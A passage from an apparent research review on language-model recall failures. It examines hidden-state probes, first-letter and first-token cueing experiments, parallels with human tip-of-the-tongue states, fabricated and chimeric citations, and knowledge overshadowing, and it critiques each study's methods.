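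Scoring may also have inflated the count. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted name. That rule would accept "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", yet they use this answer to illustrate an error. Their untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In Simhi and colleagues' 2025 study, the same model answered correctly in all six attempts on 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of those from Natural Questions. The two studies used different prompts and selected questions differently, but some of the errors Yeom and colleagues counted may be right answers in a form that the scoring missed.

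The cathedral example is also not typical of large instruction-tuned models. In the cleaner cases from the two largest models, a single token typically held about 99% of the right answer's probability mass, so the mass was not split among different spellings. The wrong token was typically about one and a half times as probable as all the right answer's tokens together. Grouping spellings before selecting an answer corrected only about 2% of these cases. If the mass really belongs to the right answer, these are selection failures that occur because the wrong token is more probable.

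### Answers that only a probe ranks first

Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge that output probabilities do not show. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score they tested, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

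Researchers asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and these probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, though narrowly, with scores of 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group".

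On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if that answer must also have a probability below 1%. These cases are closer to retrieval failures than to selection failures, because the right answer was barely available during generation. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

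The probe did not simply favour probable answers. Its training used the model's top answers as correct examples and less probable samples as incorrect ones, which should lower the probe's score for a right answer that the model never produces. But the probe may favour any real, well-formed name. One could test this by adding a real but wrong company that the model had never produced and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

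Villuri and colleagues give a reason to run such a control. When they applied probes for generated answers to new data, a baseline using ten surface features of the answers matched or outperformed the probes. Some of the 40% gap may therefore reflect surface features rather than what the model has stored.

### What the wrong answer reveals

The form of a wrong answer can point to its source. "BMW" suggests a stored competitor rather than a random company. But as with "Moss", a model could give the same answer without having stored the right one. For example, when asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama correctly answered "polar bear" six times before it answered "Arctic fox", but "Arctic fox" is also a sensible guess for a model that doesn't know the answer.

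A wrong answer's resemblance to the right one can be a poor guide to how much probability the model gave the right answer. The wrong answer "Adam Levine" shares a word with "Adam Smith" even if the model gave "Smith" almost no probability. "Moscow" looks nothing like "Saint Basil's Cathedral", even though the first tokens of the cathedral's name held half of the probability.

Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states at the last token of the answer to distinguish right answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. With the milder prompts, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did only this well using hidden states that carry information about the wrong answer itself, so the form of a wrong answer probably reveals little about whether the model had stored the right one, although a more powerful classifier might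 do better.

Simhi and colleagues separate errors made when the model has stored the right answer from errors made when it has not, which would allow a direct test. Researchers could count how often the wrong answers in each group resemble the right ones, and compare this with how often they resemble right answers to other questions by chance. Suppose the wrong answer resembled the right one in 30% of errors where the answer was stored and 20% of errors where it was not. Seeing a resemblance would then raise the probability that the answer was stored from 50% to only 60%. To learn more about a particular error, researchers would have to try other prompts or measure the probability the model assigns to the whole right name.

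## Tip-of-the-tongue tests: supplying the first letter or token

Researchers can test whether a model has stored an answer it fails to give by supplying the beginning of the answer and seeing if the model can finish it. Psychologists use the same method with people who have a word on the tip of their tongue.

### What people know about a missing word

*The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966) was the first quantitative study of tip-of-the-tongue states, according to Koriat and Lieblich (1974). Brown and McNeill chose rare words that people would probably recognise but not use, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", and read out their definitions. Anyone who got stuck on a word filled in a sheet that asked for its first letter, its number of syllables, and other words with a similar sound or meaning. Before they recalled the word, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables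 it had and which syllable carried the main stress. This knowledge was more accurate the closer they were to recalling the word.

Most people have a tip-of-the-tongue experience about once a week, and more often as they age. Alan Brown (1991) reports in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* that people find the word in about half of these cases.

There are two main explanations for tip-of-the-tongue states. In Deborah Burke and colleagues' transmission-deficit account, the links between a word's meaning and its sounds are too weak to activate the sounds fully, so the first of the two steps in word retrieval succeeds and the second fails. *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue* notes that people in this state can often give a missing noun's grammatical gender, or the occupation of someone whose name they can't produce. In the blocking account,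 a similar-sounding word comes to mind and gets in the way, which is closer to a selection failure than to the retrieval failure the first account describes.

Similar-sounding words should help recall if the links are weak, but hurt it if competitors block the target. The psychologist Gregory Jones gave people definitions such as "medieval forerunner of chemistry" (alchemy) along with a cue word such as "axial", and argued that similar sounds can block retrieval. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, found instead that cues related in sound helped more than cues related in meaning. Most later experiments also found that similar sounds help, although *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* still describes a longstanding debate.

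James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, had people read words aloud before answering general knowledge questions. When some of those words shared sounds with the answer, people answered more questions correctly and had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states. The shared sounds came from a reading task rather than an open hint, so people are less likely to have used them to search for a word that fits. Tests on language models give the letter or token openly, which makes their results harder to interpret.

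### Why proper names fail most

Proper names cause many tip-of-the-tongue states. *Modulation of proper name recall by transcranial direct current stimulation* attributes this to the fact that a proper name refers to one particular person or thing and has no synonyms. It describes the "Baker-baker paradox", in which people find it much harder to recall that someone's surname is Baker than that the person is a baker. The surname has few associations beyond its owner, while the occupation is linked to bread, cakes and shops.

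According to *Demographic factors and retrieval of object and proper names after age 70*, people who can't retrieve the name of an object tend to offer another word, but people who can't retrieve a proper name tend to say "don't know". A model that invents an author is therefore responding to a missing proper name as people mostly respond to a missing object name. Since people seldom substitute a wrong proper name, human research offers few errors to compare with fabricated authors.

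### One letter after 21 failures

Xia and colleagues adapted Brown and McNeill's method for six Qwen and Llama models. They wrote 2,406 test items, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, each pairing a definition with its word. They left out proper names and reworded the definitions so that a model could not continue a dictionary entry it had memorised. They gave each model 21 attempts at each word, one with greedy decoding and 20 with sampling. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

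The models then had to pick each word they had failed to produce from four options, shown in four orders. They chose correctly in at least three orders for 89% of the English failures and 78% of the Chinese ones. In the nearest comparable test of people, a 2016 study that Xia and colleagues cite, participants recognised only 34% of the general knowledge answers they had failed to recall; guessing would have given 25%. The materials differed, but the large gap suggests that the models often worked out which option fitted the definition. When the researchers chose wrong options that overlapped more with the definition, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised English words fell from 11.2 to 5.7.

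The main test therefore gave the model no options to choose from. It supplied the first letter of the English word, or the first character of the Chinese word, and sampled 20 more answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had answered "isolationism" every time when the target was "unilateralism". With the letter u, it gave the target in all 20 samples, and with a wrong letter, in none.

The test needs a comparison in which the models are asked again without a letter, because a model that fails 21 times may still be able to produce the word. A word that a model gives 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 samples, so some failed words will appear in a second round even without the letter. The table shows the share of failed words that the models produced at least once.

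| Second round | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages.

The first letter could also help by showing which of several good answers the researchers had in mind. To check this, three annotators judged the definitions of 640 English words that models had failed to name. They found that 330 definitions pointed to a single word and 310 did not. Giving the first letter added 50.5 points for the first group and 50.1 for the second. If the letter had mainly resolved ambiguity, the second group should have gained more.

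### Retrieval or constrained search

A model could produce these results without having stored a link between the definition and the word. It could use the definition to work out roughly what kind of word it needs, then search its vocabulary for one that starts with the right letter. "Unilateralism", the study's most striking example, would be easy to find this way because few other words for a foreign policy begin with u. The failure after a wrong letter fits both explanations, since neither retrieving a stored link nor searching by first letter would lead from p to "unilateralism".

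To narrow the possible explanations, Xia and colleagues first gave the models definitions and first letters of invented words. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This rules out the idea that they build an answer from any string of letters that fits, but not that they search through real words, especially as the prompt asked for a real word.

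The next control used decoys, which are real words related to the definition but not correct answers. Given a decoy's first letter, four models produced the decoy for 14–21% of the English definitions. A letter can therefore bring out a wrong word, which suggests that the models do some searching. Given the target's first letter for the same definitions, they produced the target 53–73% of the time. The target was scored more leniently, which explains part of this difference. Under the same scoring for both words, the models still produced targets more often than decoys, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9 for the English definitions and 1.6 to 2.0 for the Chinese ones.

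The target also fits the definition better than most decoys do, so a search for a matching word would favor it too. The most informative comparison therefore uses only decoys that fit about as well as the target. In English, the models produced 61.8% of the targets and 32.9% of these decoys. In Chinese, the figures were 32.0% and 30.8%.

The decoy rate gives a rough estimate of how often a search succeeds without a stored link. Applying the correction for guessing used for near misses gives (0.618 − 0.329) / (1 − 0.329), or about 43%, as the share of English targets that need some explanation besides fit, and about 2% for Chinese. The English estimate is imprecise because it is based on 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference between target and decoy rates runs from 8 to 48 points. The targets may also have been more common than the decoys, or have appeared more often near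 the words of the definition, and either would favour them in a search.

Two other results are harder to interpret. If the first letter narrows a search, it should help more when few words begin with it. The models recovered 65% of the words with the least common first letters and 56% of those with the most common, a difference that could be due to chance. But a search would depend on how many *fitting* words share the letter, which the researchers did not count. Given the first letter, the models also recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. Either the recognition test misses a good deal of stored knowledge, or the letter does more than help the models retrieve it.

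Xia and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step, without giving them a letter. The share of failed English words the models produced was 31.1 points higher than in a plain retry with the same number of samples. In Chinese the gain was only 5.8 points. Without a hint, the models must have reached these words from information they already had, although they may have done so by listing candidates.

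### What models report about their failures

In people, the tip-of-the-tongue state is defined by the feeling that one can or will remember something, as Cleary and Schwartz (2025) describe it in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*. Xia and colleagues did not assume that a model's reports mean the same thing, so they defined its failures by behaviour and then checked whether the reports matched.

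Across the models, reports of knowing a word but being unable to retrieve it were about equally likely whether or not the model later recognised the word. The odds ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no relation. Qwen2.5-72B could have given such a report for the word describing the foreign policy, but it answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected that answer, it replied that it didn't know the word.

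How often a model reports a tip-of-the-tongue state seems to depend mostly on the model. On the same 1,503 English words, Gemma-3-27B claimed 4 times to know a word it couldn't retrieve, while Mistral-7B did so 1,468 times. Numerical confidence ratings were hardly better. Measures computed from the model, such as how much its sampled answers vary, distinguished failures from successes with AUROCs of 0.52–0.84. But the other five models' failure rate on the same word was a better predictor (0.86–0.93), so these measures may largely reflect how hard the word is. None of these measures reliably separated recognised from unrecognised failures.

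The closest parallel to Brown and McNeill's finding would be a model that knows the first letter of a word it can't produce. This is difficult to test because a model that correctly answers "adventure" may say in a new conversation that the word starts with E, the definition having led it to "escapade" instead. Xia and colleagues solved this by asking for the first letter right after rejecting a wrong answer. They do not report how often the models correctly guessed the first letter of a word they had failed to produce, so it remains unclear whether models have such partial knowledge.

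### The first token of a factual answer

The word test excluded proper names, which make up most fabricated entities. Sok and colleagues used general knowledge questions, and about 64% of the answers were people, places, organisations or titles of works. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so that the first token never gave away the whole answer.

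The weakest of the 16 models, Gemma-3 270M, corrected 22% of its errors this way. All but the three weakest corrected between 40% and 49%, with little difference between models of 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The cue fixed 66% of errors where the right first token had ranked second to fifth among the model's predictions, and 30% where it had ranked below 1,000th. In 7% of errors, the model's answer already began with the right token, as with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", and the cue changed almost nothing.

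A token gives the model more information than a letter. In the English questions, the first token averaged three to four characters, and longer tokens helped more. The cue also narrows the possible answers, so Sok and colleagues checked in several ways how much of the improvement comes from that.

In one check, the researchers supplied a plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's own most likely candidates. Accuracy fell by 7–15 points in the two Llama models. The researchers conclude that narrowing the possible answers does not help by itself. But a wrong first token also rules out the right answer, so a search limited to answers beginning with that token would fail too.

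Sok and colleagues also tested whether the cue works by giving the answer away. If it does, tokens that begin only one answer in the collection should help most. They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared the cue with the best result any of those candidates could give. The cue's advantage was about 8 points for tokens that begin a single answer, 10–16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers, and nearly zero for tokens shared by more than 20. The token alone doesn't easily explain the advantage in the middle group, because the model also had to use the question to choose among the answers. However, any search that combines the token and the question would do the same. The result for the most widely shared tokens suggests that this cue would help little with journal articles whose titles start with "The".

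The researchers also compared the cue with reasoning. Llama-3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 sampled chains of reasoning for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The overlap suggests that the cue often brings out answers the model can reach without it. Easily guessed answers would also produce an overlap, since the model gets 16 attempts.

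### Swapping the cues

Sok and colleagues' most careful control swaps first tokens between two questions with the same type of answer. If one answer is Paris and the other is London, the model receives each question once with the first token of "Paris" and once with the first token of "London". Each token is the right start once and the wrong start once, which controls for tokens that nearly always continue the same way, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo". The researchers report the cases where the model had given the two starts probabilities within a factor of 2.7 of each other and neither question's right start was among its likely candidates.

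The four models tested changed their answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one. But in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%, they were more confident in the rest of the answer after the right start. Confidence was measured by how concentrated the probabilities of the following tokens were. Choosing the more confident of the two continuations raised Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on these questions from 15.3% to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when it was given only the right start.

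This control rules out effects of the particular token, the broad type of answer and the initial probability, but not of how well the possible answers fit the question. Suppose a model has stored nothing about Aasheim's birthplace except that it must be a Norwegian town. It can continue "Mol" to Molde with some confidence, but it has no obvious Norwegian town to complete "Bar", which is taken from a question whose answer is Barcelona. The model would then show a preference for the right start even though it had never stored the birthplace. Sok and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B with narrower types, such as city instead of location, and this preference shrank only slightly. But even "city" is much broader than "Norwegian town". A stricter test would compare "Mol" with "Mos", which also begins a Norwegian town's name, much as Xia and colleagues compared targets with decoys that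 fitted equally well.

Models had trouble finding the right start on their own. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. At least one of the answers was right for 64% of the questions. But choosing the answer with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.0% from an ordinary search over likely continuations.

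The reason is that the correct first character has to lead to a more confident continuation than the one the model chose. On questions where the model's first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative 83% of the time, but it beat the model's chosen character only 40% of the time. This pattern resembles a selection failure with a strong competitor, but it would also happen if the model had merely found two plausible answers and preferred the wrong one.

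### Why one test on facts found almost nothing

Xia and colleagues also tried their cue on 300 facts, with little success. Four models had 303 failures in which they could still recognise the answer. Giving the correct first letter or digit produced the answer in 6 of these (2.0%), and giving a wrong one did so in 4 (1.3%). This seems to contradict Sok and colleagues, whose cue corrected over 40% of factual errors in most models.

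The 2.0% figure is probably so low because most of the failures were in arithmetic. The 300 facts consisted of 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. Each of the four models failed on 96 to 101 of them, even though the models range from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues do not break the failures down by kind, but models of this size know most capitals and elements. If every model failed on all 90 products, only 33 of the 393 failures would involve a capital or an element. A model normally has to calculate a product rather than retrieve it, and knowing the first digit leaves most of the calculation to do. The 2.0% is therefore weak evidence about whether a cue helps with facts that a model might have stored.

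The procedures also differ. Xia and colleagues counted a failure only after 21 wrong attempts, while Sok and colleagues counted a single wrong greedy answer as a failure, which is often easier to correct. Xia and colleagues mentioned a letter in the prompt, while Sok and colleagues put a token, usually longer than one letter, into the reply, so the model had to continue from it.

The form of the cue can reverse its effect. When Sok and colleagues started Llama-3.1 8B's reply with only the answer's first letter, accuracy fell by 7–13 points, and one answer changed from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. The model does not normally begin "George" with a single "G". When they instead let the model begin with any token that starts with the right letter, exact-match accuracy rose by 10.5 points. A fair comparison would give both kinds of cue for the same questions, after the same number of failures,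 and report capitals separately from multiplication.

### Looking for the name before the cue

Xia and colleagues conclude that to separate retrieval from constrained search, researchers would need to read the target from the model's hidden states before supplying the letter. Cárdenas Piepereit made a first attempt at this using descriptions of objects. The experiment suggested that the hidden states after a description already carry some information about the object's name.

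Further checks weaken this result. The large effects came from copying the states of the entire description into another prompt, which is close to showing the model the description. Copying only the final state, halfway through the layers, made the name on average no more than about 1.16 times as probable as copying from an unrelated description did. In Phi-3-mini, three-quarters of the way through the layers, copying from the description of a similar object often worked almost as well as copying from the right one, so the states at that depth may contain the object's category rather than its name.

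Cárdenas Piepereit also compared objects that a model could name with objects it couldn't, to see whether a description and its paraphrase led to similar states. In Phi-3-mini, the two states were about as similar for the unnamed objects as for the named ones. In SmolLM2, they were less similar for the unnamed objects, but this result depended on the method of analysis. Qwen2-0.5B provided too few pairs to draw a conclusion. The comparison measures how consistently a model represents a description, so it couldn't have shown whether the name was present. Cárdenas Piepereit had planned to test first letters and syllables as hints but didn't do so.

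A decisive version of the test would use definitions that fit two real words equally well: a target, which is the established answer, and a decoy. After the model had failed repeatedly, researchers would measure how strongly its hidden states favour the target over the decoy, then supply a first letter. If the letter helps the model retrieve a stored link, it should help most with the targets that the hidden states already favoured most strongly. Removing the difference between target and decoy from the hidden states should also remove the target's advantage. If the letter only guides a search, the hidden states should favour neither word beforehand, and each word's first letter should help equally.

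For proper names, training offers a cleaner test. A model that has never seen Aasheim's birthplace still has "Molde" stored as the name of a town, so producing only real town names doesn't show that it has stored the link between Aasheim and Molde. Researchers could invent several hundred botanists, train a model on the birthplaces of half of them, and mention the other half without saying where they were born. For each birthplace the model then gets wrong, they would supply the first token of the answer, using an arbitrarily assigned town for the second half. The success rate in the second half would show how often the model can guess the town from the cue, and any excess in the first half would be retrieval.

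## Mixed-up records: errors inside one reference and confusion between similar items

In cueing experiments, a model has to produce a single word or name. A journal article reference has many parts, and a model can recall some of them and get others wrong, or combine parts from references to different articles.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model gave a reference that doesn't exist, but Niimi traced most of its parts to real works.

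| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 paper on product preferences with Vijay Mahajan |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
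| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Year, volume and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Niimi infers that the model combined several real entries into one. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, "author bricolage", in which a model recombines surnames from the right field into an author list that no paper has. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports nine "chimeric" references among 9,012 in published survey papers on AI. One cites a real dataset paper but adds co-authors, lengthens the title and names the wrong conference.

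### Which details a model gets right

In the main study, Niimi had GPT-4.1 suggest five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text. Among the references that matched a real paper, similarity to the real record rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75).

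Niimi's comparison of references by citation count is also weaker than it looks. References above the median of 818 citations scored 1.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the rest scored 0.73. These averages are possible only if they include the 17 invented references, which presumably count as having no citations. Without them, the lower group would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

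Niimi also estimates that GPT-4.1 reproduces a reference almost word for word above roughly 1,200 citations, the count for the least-cited paper in the group it reproduced nearly perfectly. Errors still occur above that level, and Niimi's examples of them involve papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations. The level at which recall becomes reliable would also depend on the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, collected 8,913 references from 38 models. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

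Niimi then checked seven fields in the 68 partly wrong references. As citation counts rose, titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journals improved only from around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable. The accuracy of the year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi proposes that a model learns the fields in roughly this order because people mention titles and first authors in many places, but give page numbers only in reference lists. Niimi also suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active.

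*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found a different order in a much larger sample. Nine open models produced 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and lists of 5, 10 or 15. The researchers checked each reference against the OpenAlex database, and had another model search the web when the result was doubtful. The table shows the percentage of correct details in lists of 15. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.

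| | Authors | Title | Year | Journal or conference | DOI | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Range across nine models | 3.4–13.3 | 10.9–40.2 | 21.5–40.6 | 12.5–38.6 | 6.4–53.5 | 0.4–8.0 |

The author field was the least accurate in every model. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy, but the first two references in a list were clearly more accurate than the later ones, so models seem to begin with the papers they learned best.

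Newer commercial models do much better than these. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. With low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references closely matched a real paper's title and authors, compared with 84.8% with high effort.

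### Why the two studies disagree

Niimi found that first authors are among the earliest fields a model learns and years are the last. Chen and colleagues found that authors are the least accurate field and years are about as accurate as titles. Much of this conflict comes from how the two studies measured accuracy.

Niimi scored the first author separately from the co-authors, while Chen and colleagues scored authors as one field, apparently requiring the whole list to be right. If a model gets each name right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every name right in 41% of four-author lists and 21% of seven-author lists. Niimi also found that co-authors need far more citations than first authors to be recalled correctly, so the studies agree that complete author lists are hard to get right.

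Scoring the author list as a whole also treats one missing name the same as an entirely invented list. People often leave names out too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined published papers on computing education and found that missing names were by far the most common author error. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only citations with more than half of the listed authors wrong. It found none in the 2021 conference proceedings it checked and several in every set from 2025.

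The scoring in Niimi's study favoured titles, because a reference counted as partly correct only if its title led to a real paper. References with unrecognisable titles were classed as invented, and their fields were not scored.

The results for years are harder to compare. Niimi's correlation measures whether accuracy rises with citations, not how high it is. If a model got the year right 40% of the time for obscure and famous papers alike, the correlation would be zero. Niimi's prompt may also have affected the years, because it asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four errors that Niimi prints in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022, so GPT-4.1 may have copied the year from the sample.

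In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of correct years may overstate how well models recall them. A model can often guess when a topic was popular, and when the OpenAlex search returned several candidates, the researchers chose the best match partly by how close its year was. One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had the right year in 21.5% of references but the right title in only 10.9%. At least about half of its correct years therefore came with a wrong title, so a correct year is poor evidence that the model had retrieved the paper.

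Niimi's sample of 68 references is also too small to establish a detailed order. The 95% interval for the year's correlation runs from about −0.20 to 0.27, and the correlations for titles, co-authors and first authors (0.60, 0.57 and 0.50) are too close together to rank. Chen and colleagues have many references, but their models answered the same 50 requests in 24 versions, so many of the same papers probably recur.

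The DOI results have their own problem. Qwen2.5-32B got the DOI right more often than the title, which is odd because a DOI is mostly an arbitrary string. At least 13% of its references must have had a DOI that counted as correct and a title that did not. Chen and colleagues looked up a reference by its DOI whenever it had one. If the model invents a DOI that happens to belong to another paper, the search returns that paper and the DOI automatically counts as correct. This is quite likely for arXiv preprints, because arXiv numbers its papers in sequence. The same lookup could make a correct title and author list seem wrong by comparing them with the unrelated paper.

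The web search may have caught some of these cases, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a DOI that belongs to a different work as an error. Mobini and colleagues also used DOIs to find papers, but they accepted a match only if the title and authors agreed.

Even a reliable measure of accuracy would not show which fields a model has learned. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on topics where most important papers appear at conferences. Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and listed conference papers and preprints. With reasoning, they followed it more often, but they also presented more conference papers as journal articles (rising from 2.8% to 9.2% of GPT-5.2's references and from 4.4% to 10.0% of Gemini's). One model listed a well-known NeurIPS paper as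 an IEEE journal article and invented matching page numbers. It may well have stored the right venue and changed it to satisfy the request. Asking the same model for that paper's venue without the restriction would test this.

### Separate signals for separate fields

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B by training a probe for each field on the hidden states of that field's tokens. Within a field, the probes distinguished correct from incorrect details with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92. On other fields, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

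The poor transfer may have a simpler explanation. An author probe is trained only on names, and a DOI is mostly digits, so the probe may fail on DOIs because the tokens are so different. Training a probe on first authors and testing it on last authors would avoid this problem. The probes may also rely partly on surface features, such as very common surnames. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, before the model had done much processing. In Mistral-Small-24B, probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the separation is not a general property of language models.

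The researchers then looked for individual neurons, the units inside the MLP layers, whose activity predicted errors. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.8 million. The next table shows the percentage of correct details when they switched off a field's neurons, switched off random neurons, or multiplied the activity of the field's neurons by four.

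| Field | No change | Own neurons off | Random neurons off | Own neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the neurons chosen for a field clearly improved accuracy only for titles and authors, by roughly six references each out of about 100. DOI accuracy barely changed, year accuracy fell slightly, and journal accuracy fell as much as it did with random neurons off. Chen and colleagues emphasise that switching off the chosen neurons worked better than switching off random ones for four of the five fields. But switching off random neurons lowered accuracy for every field, so the chosen neurons could give a better result without improving accuracy.

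The neurons also don't seem to be specific to their fields. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it.

Multiplying the neurons' activity had larger effects, but the researchers didn't try this with random neurons. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a fault in recalling titles.

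### How people mix up memories

Several kinds of human error resemble mixed references. In 1992, Mark Reinitz and colleagues showed people nonsense words and drawings of faces, then tested them with new items assembled from parts of the old ones. People often said they had seen these combinations before, and they made this mistake, called a *memory conjunction error*, more often than they falsely recognised items that included a new part. The comparison is essential because people sometimes claim to recognise things they have never seen. Memory conjunction errors seem to show that people can store the parts of an experience without firmly linking them.

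People can have a false memory without a stored source for it. After hearing a list such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream", they often falsely recall hearing "sleep" because the theme of the list suggests it.

Parents sometimes call one child by another's name. This is a selection failure, because the parent knows both names and says a whole wrong name rather than a mixture of the two. The wrong name usually belongs to someone in the same group, such as another child.

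Shared details can also slow memory without causing a mistake. In a 1974 experiment, John Anderson had participants learn facts that paired a person with a place, such as a doctor in a park. The more facts shared a person or a place, the longer participants took to decide whether they had learned a particular pairing. Psychologists call this the *fan effect*, after the number of links that fan out from each item.

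### Interference in language models

In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) adapted Anderson's experiment for language models. They listed pairings of people and places in a prompt and asked the model whether a given pairing was among them. A fan effect would make the model less certain about people and places that appeared in more pairings.

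The researchers first tested six models on lists of common objects and animals. Only Mistral and SOLAR showed a clear effect, so the researchers used those two to test pairings of people and places. Both models were less certain that a pairing was absent when the person appeared in more of the pairings on the list. SOLAR showed the reverse effect for places. Neither model showed a significant effect for pairings on the list. The researchers left out answers with low probabilities and chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. The list was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test interference between facts stored in the weights.

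In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different answers, making one kind more common than the other. *Overshadowing* occurs when the model ignores the words that distinguish the rarer statement and gives the common answer. In their example, someone asks for a famous singer in North Korea and the model names Kim Jong Un.

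They measured overshadowing as

*R* = P(common answer, given the rarer question) / P(common answer, given the common question)

If *P* is how many times more frequent the common statements are, their law is

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*<sub>c</sub>)

where α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same amount to *R*. The same form holds for the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive words, and for the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues used the law to predict error rates in models they fine-tuned on other tasks, and their predictions were off by 8% on average.

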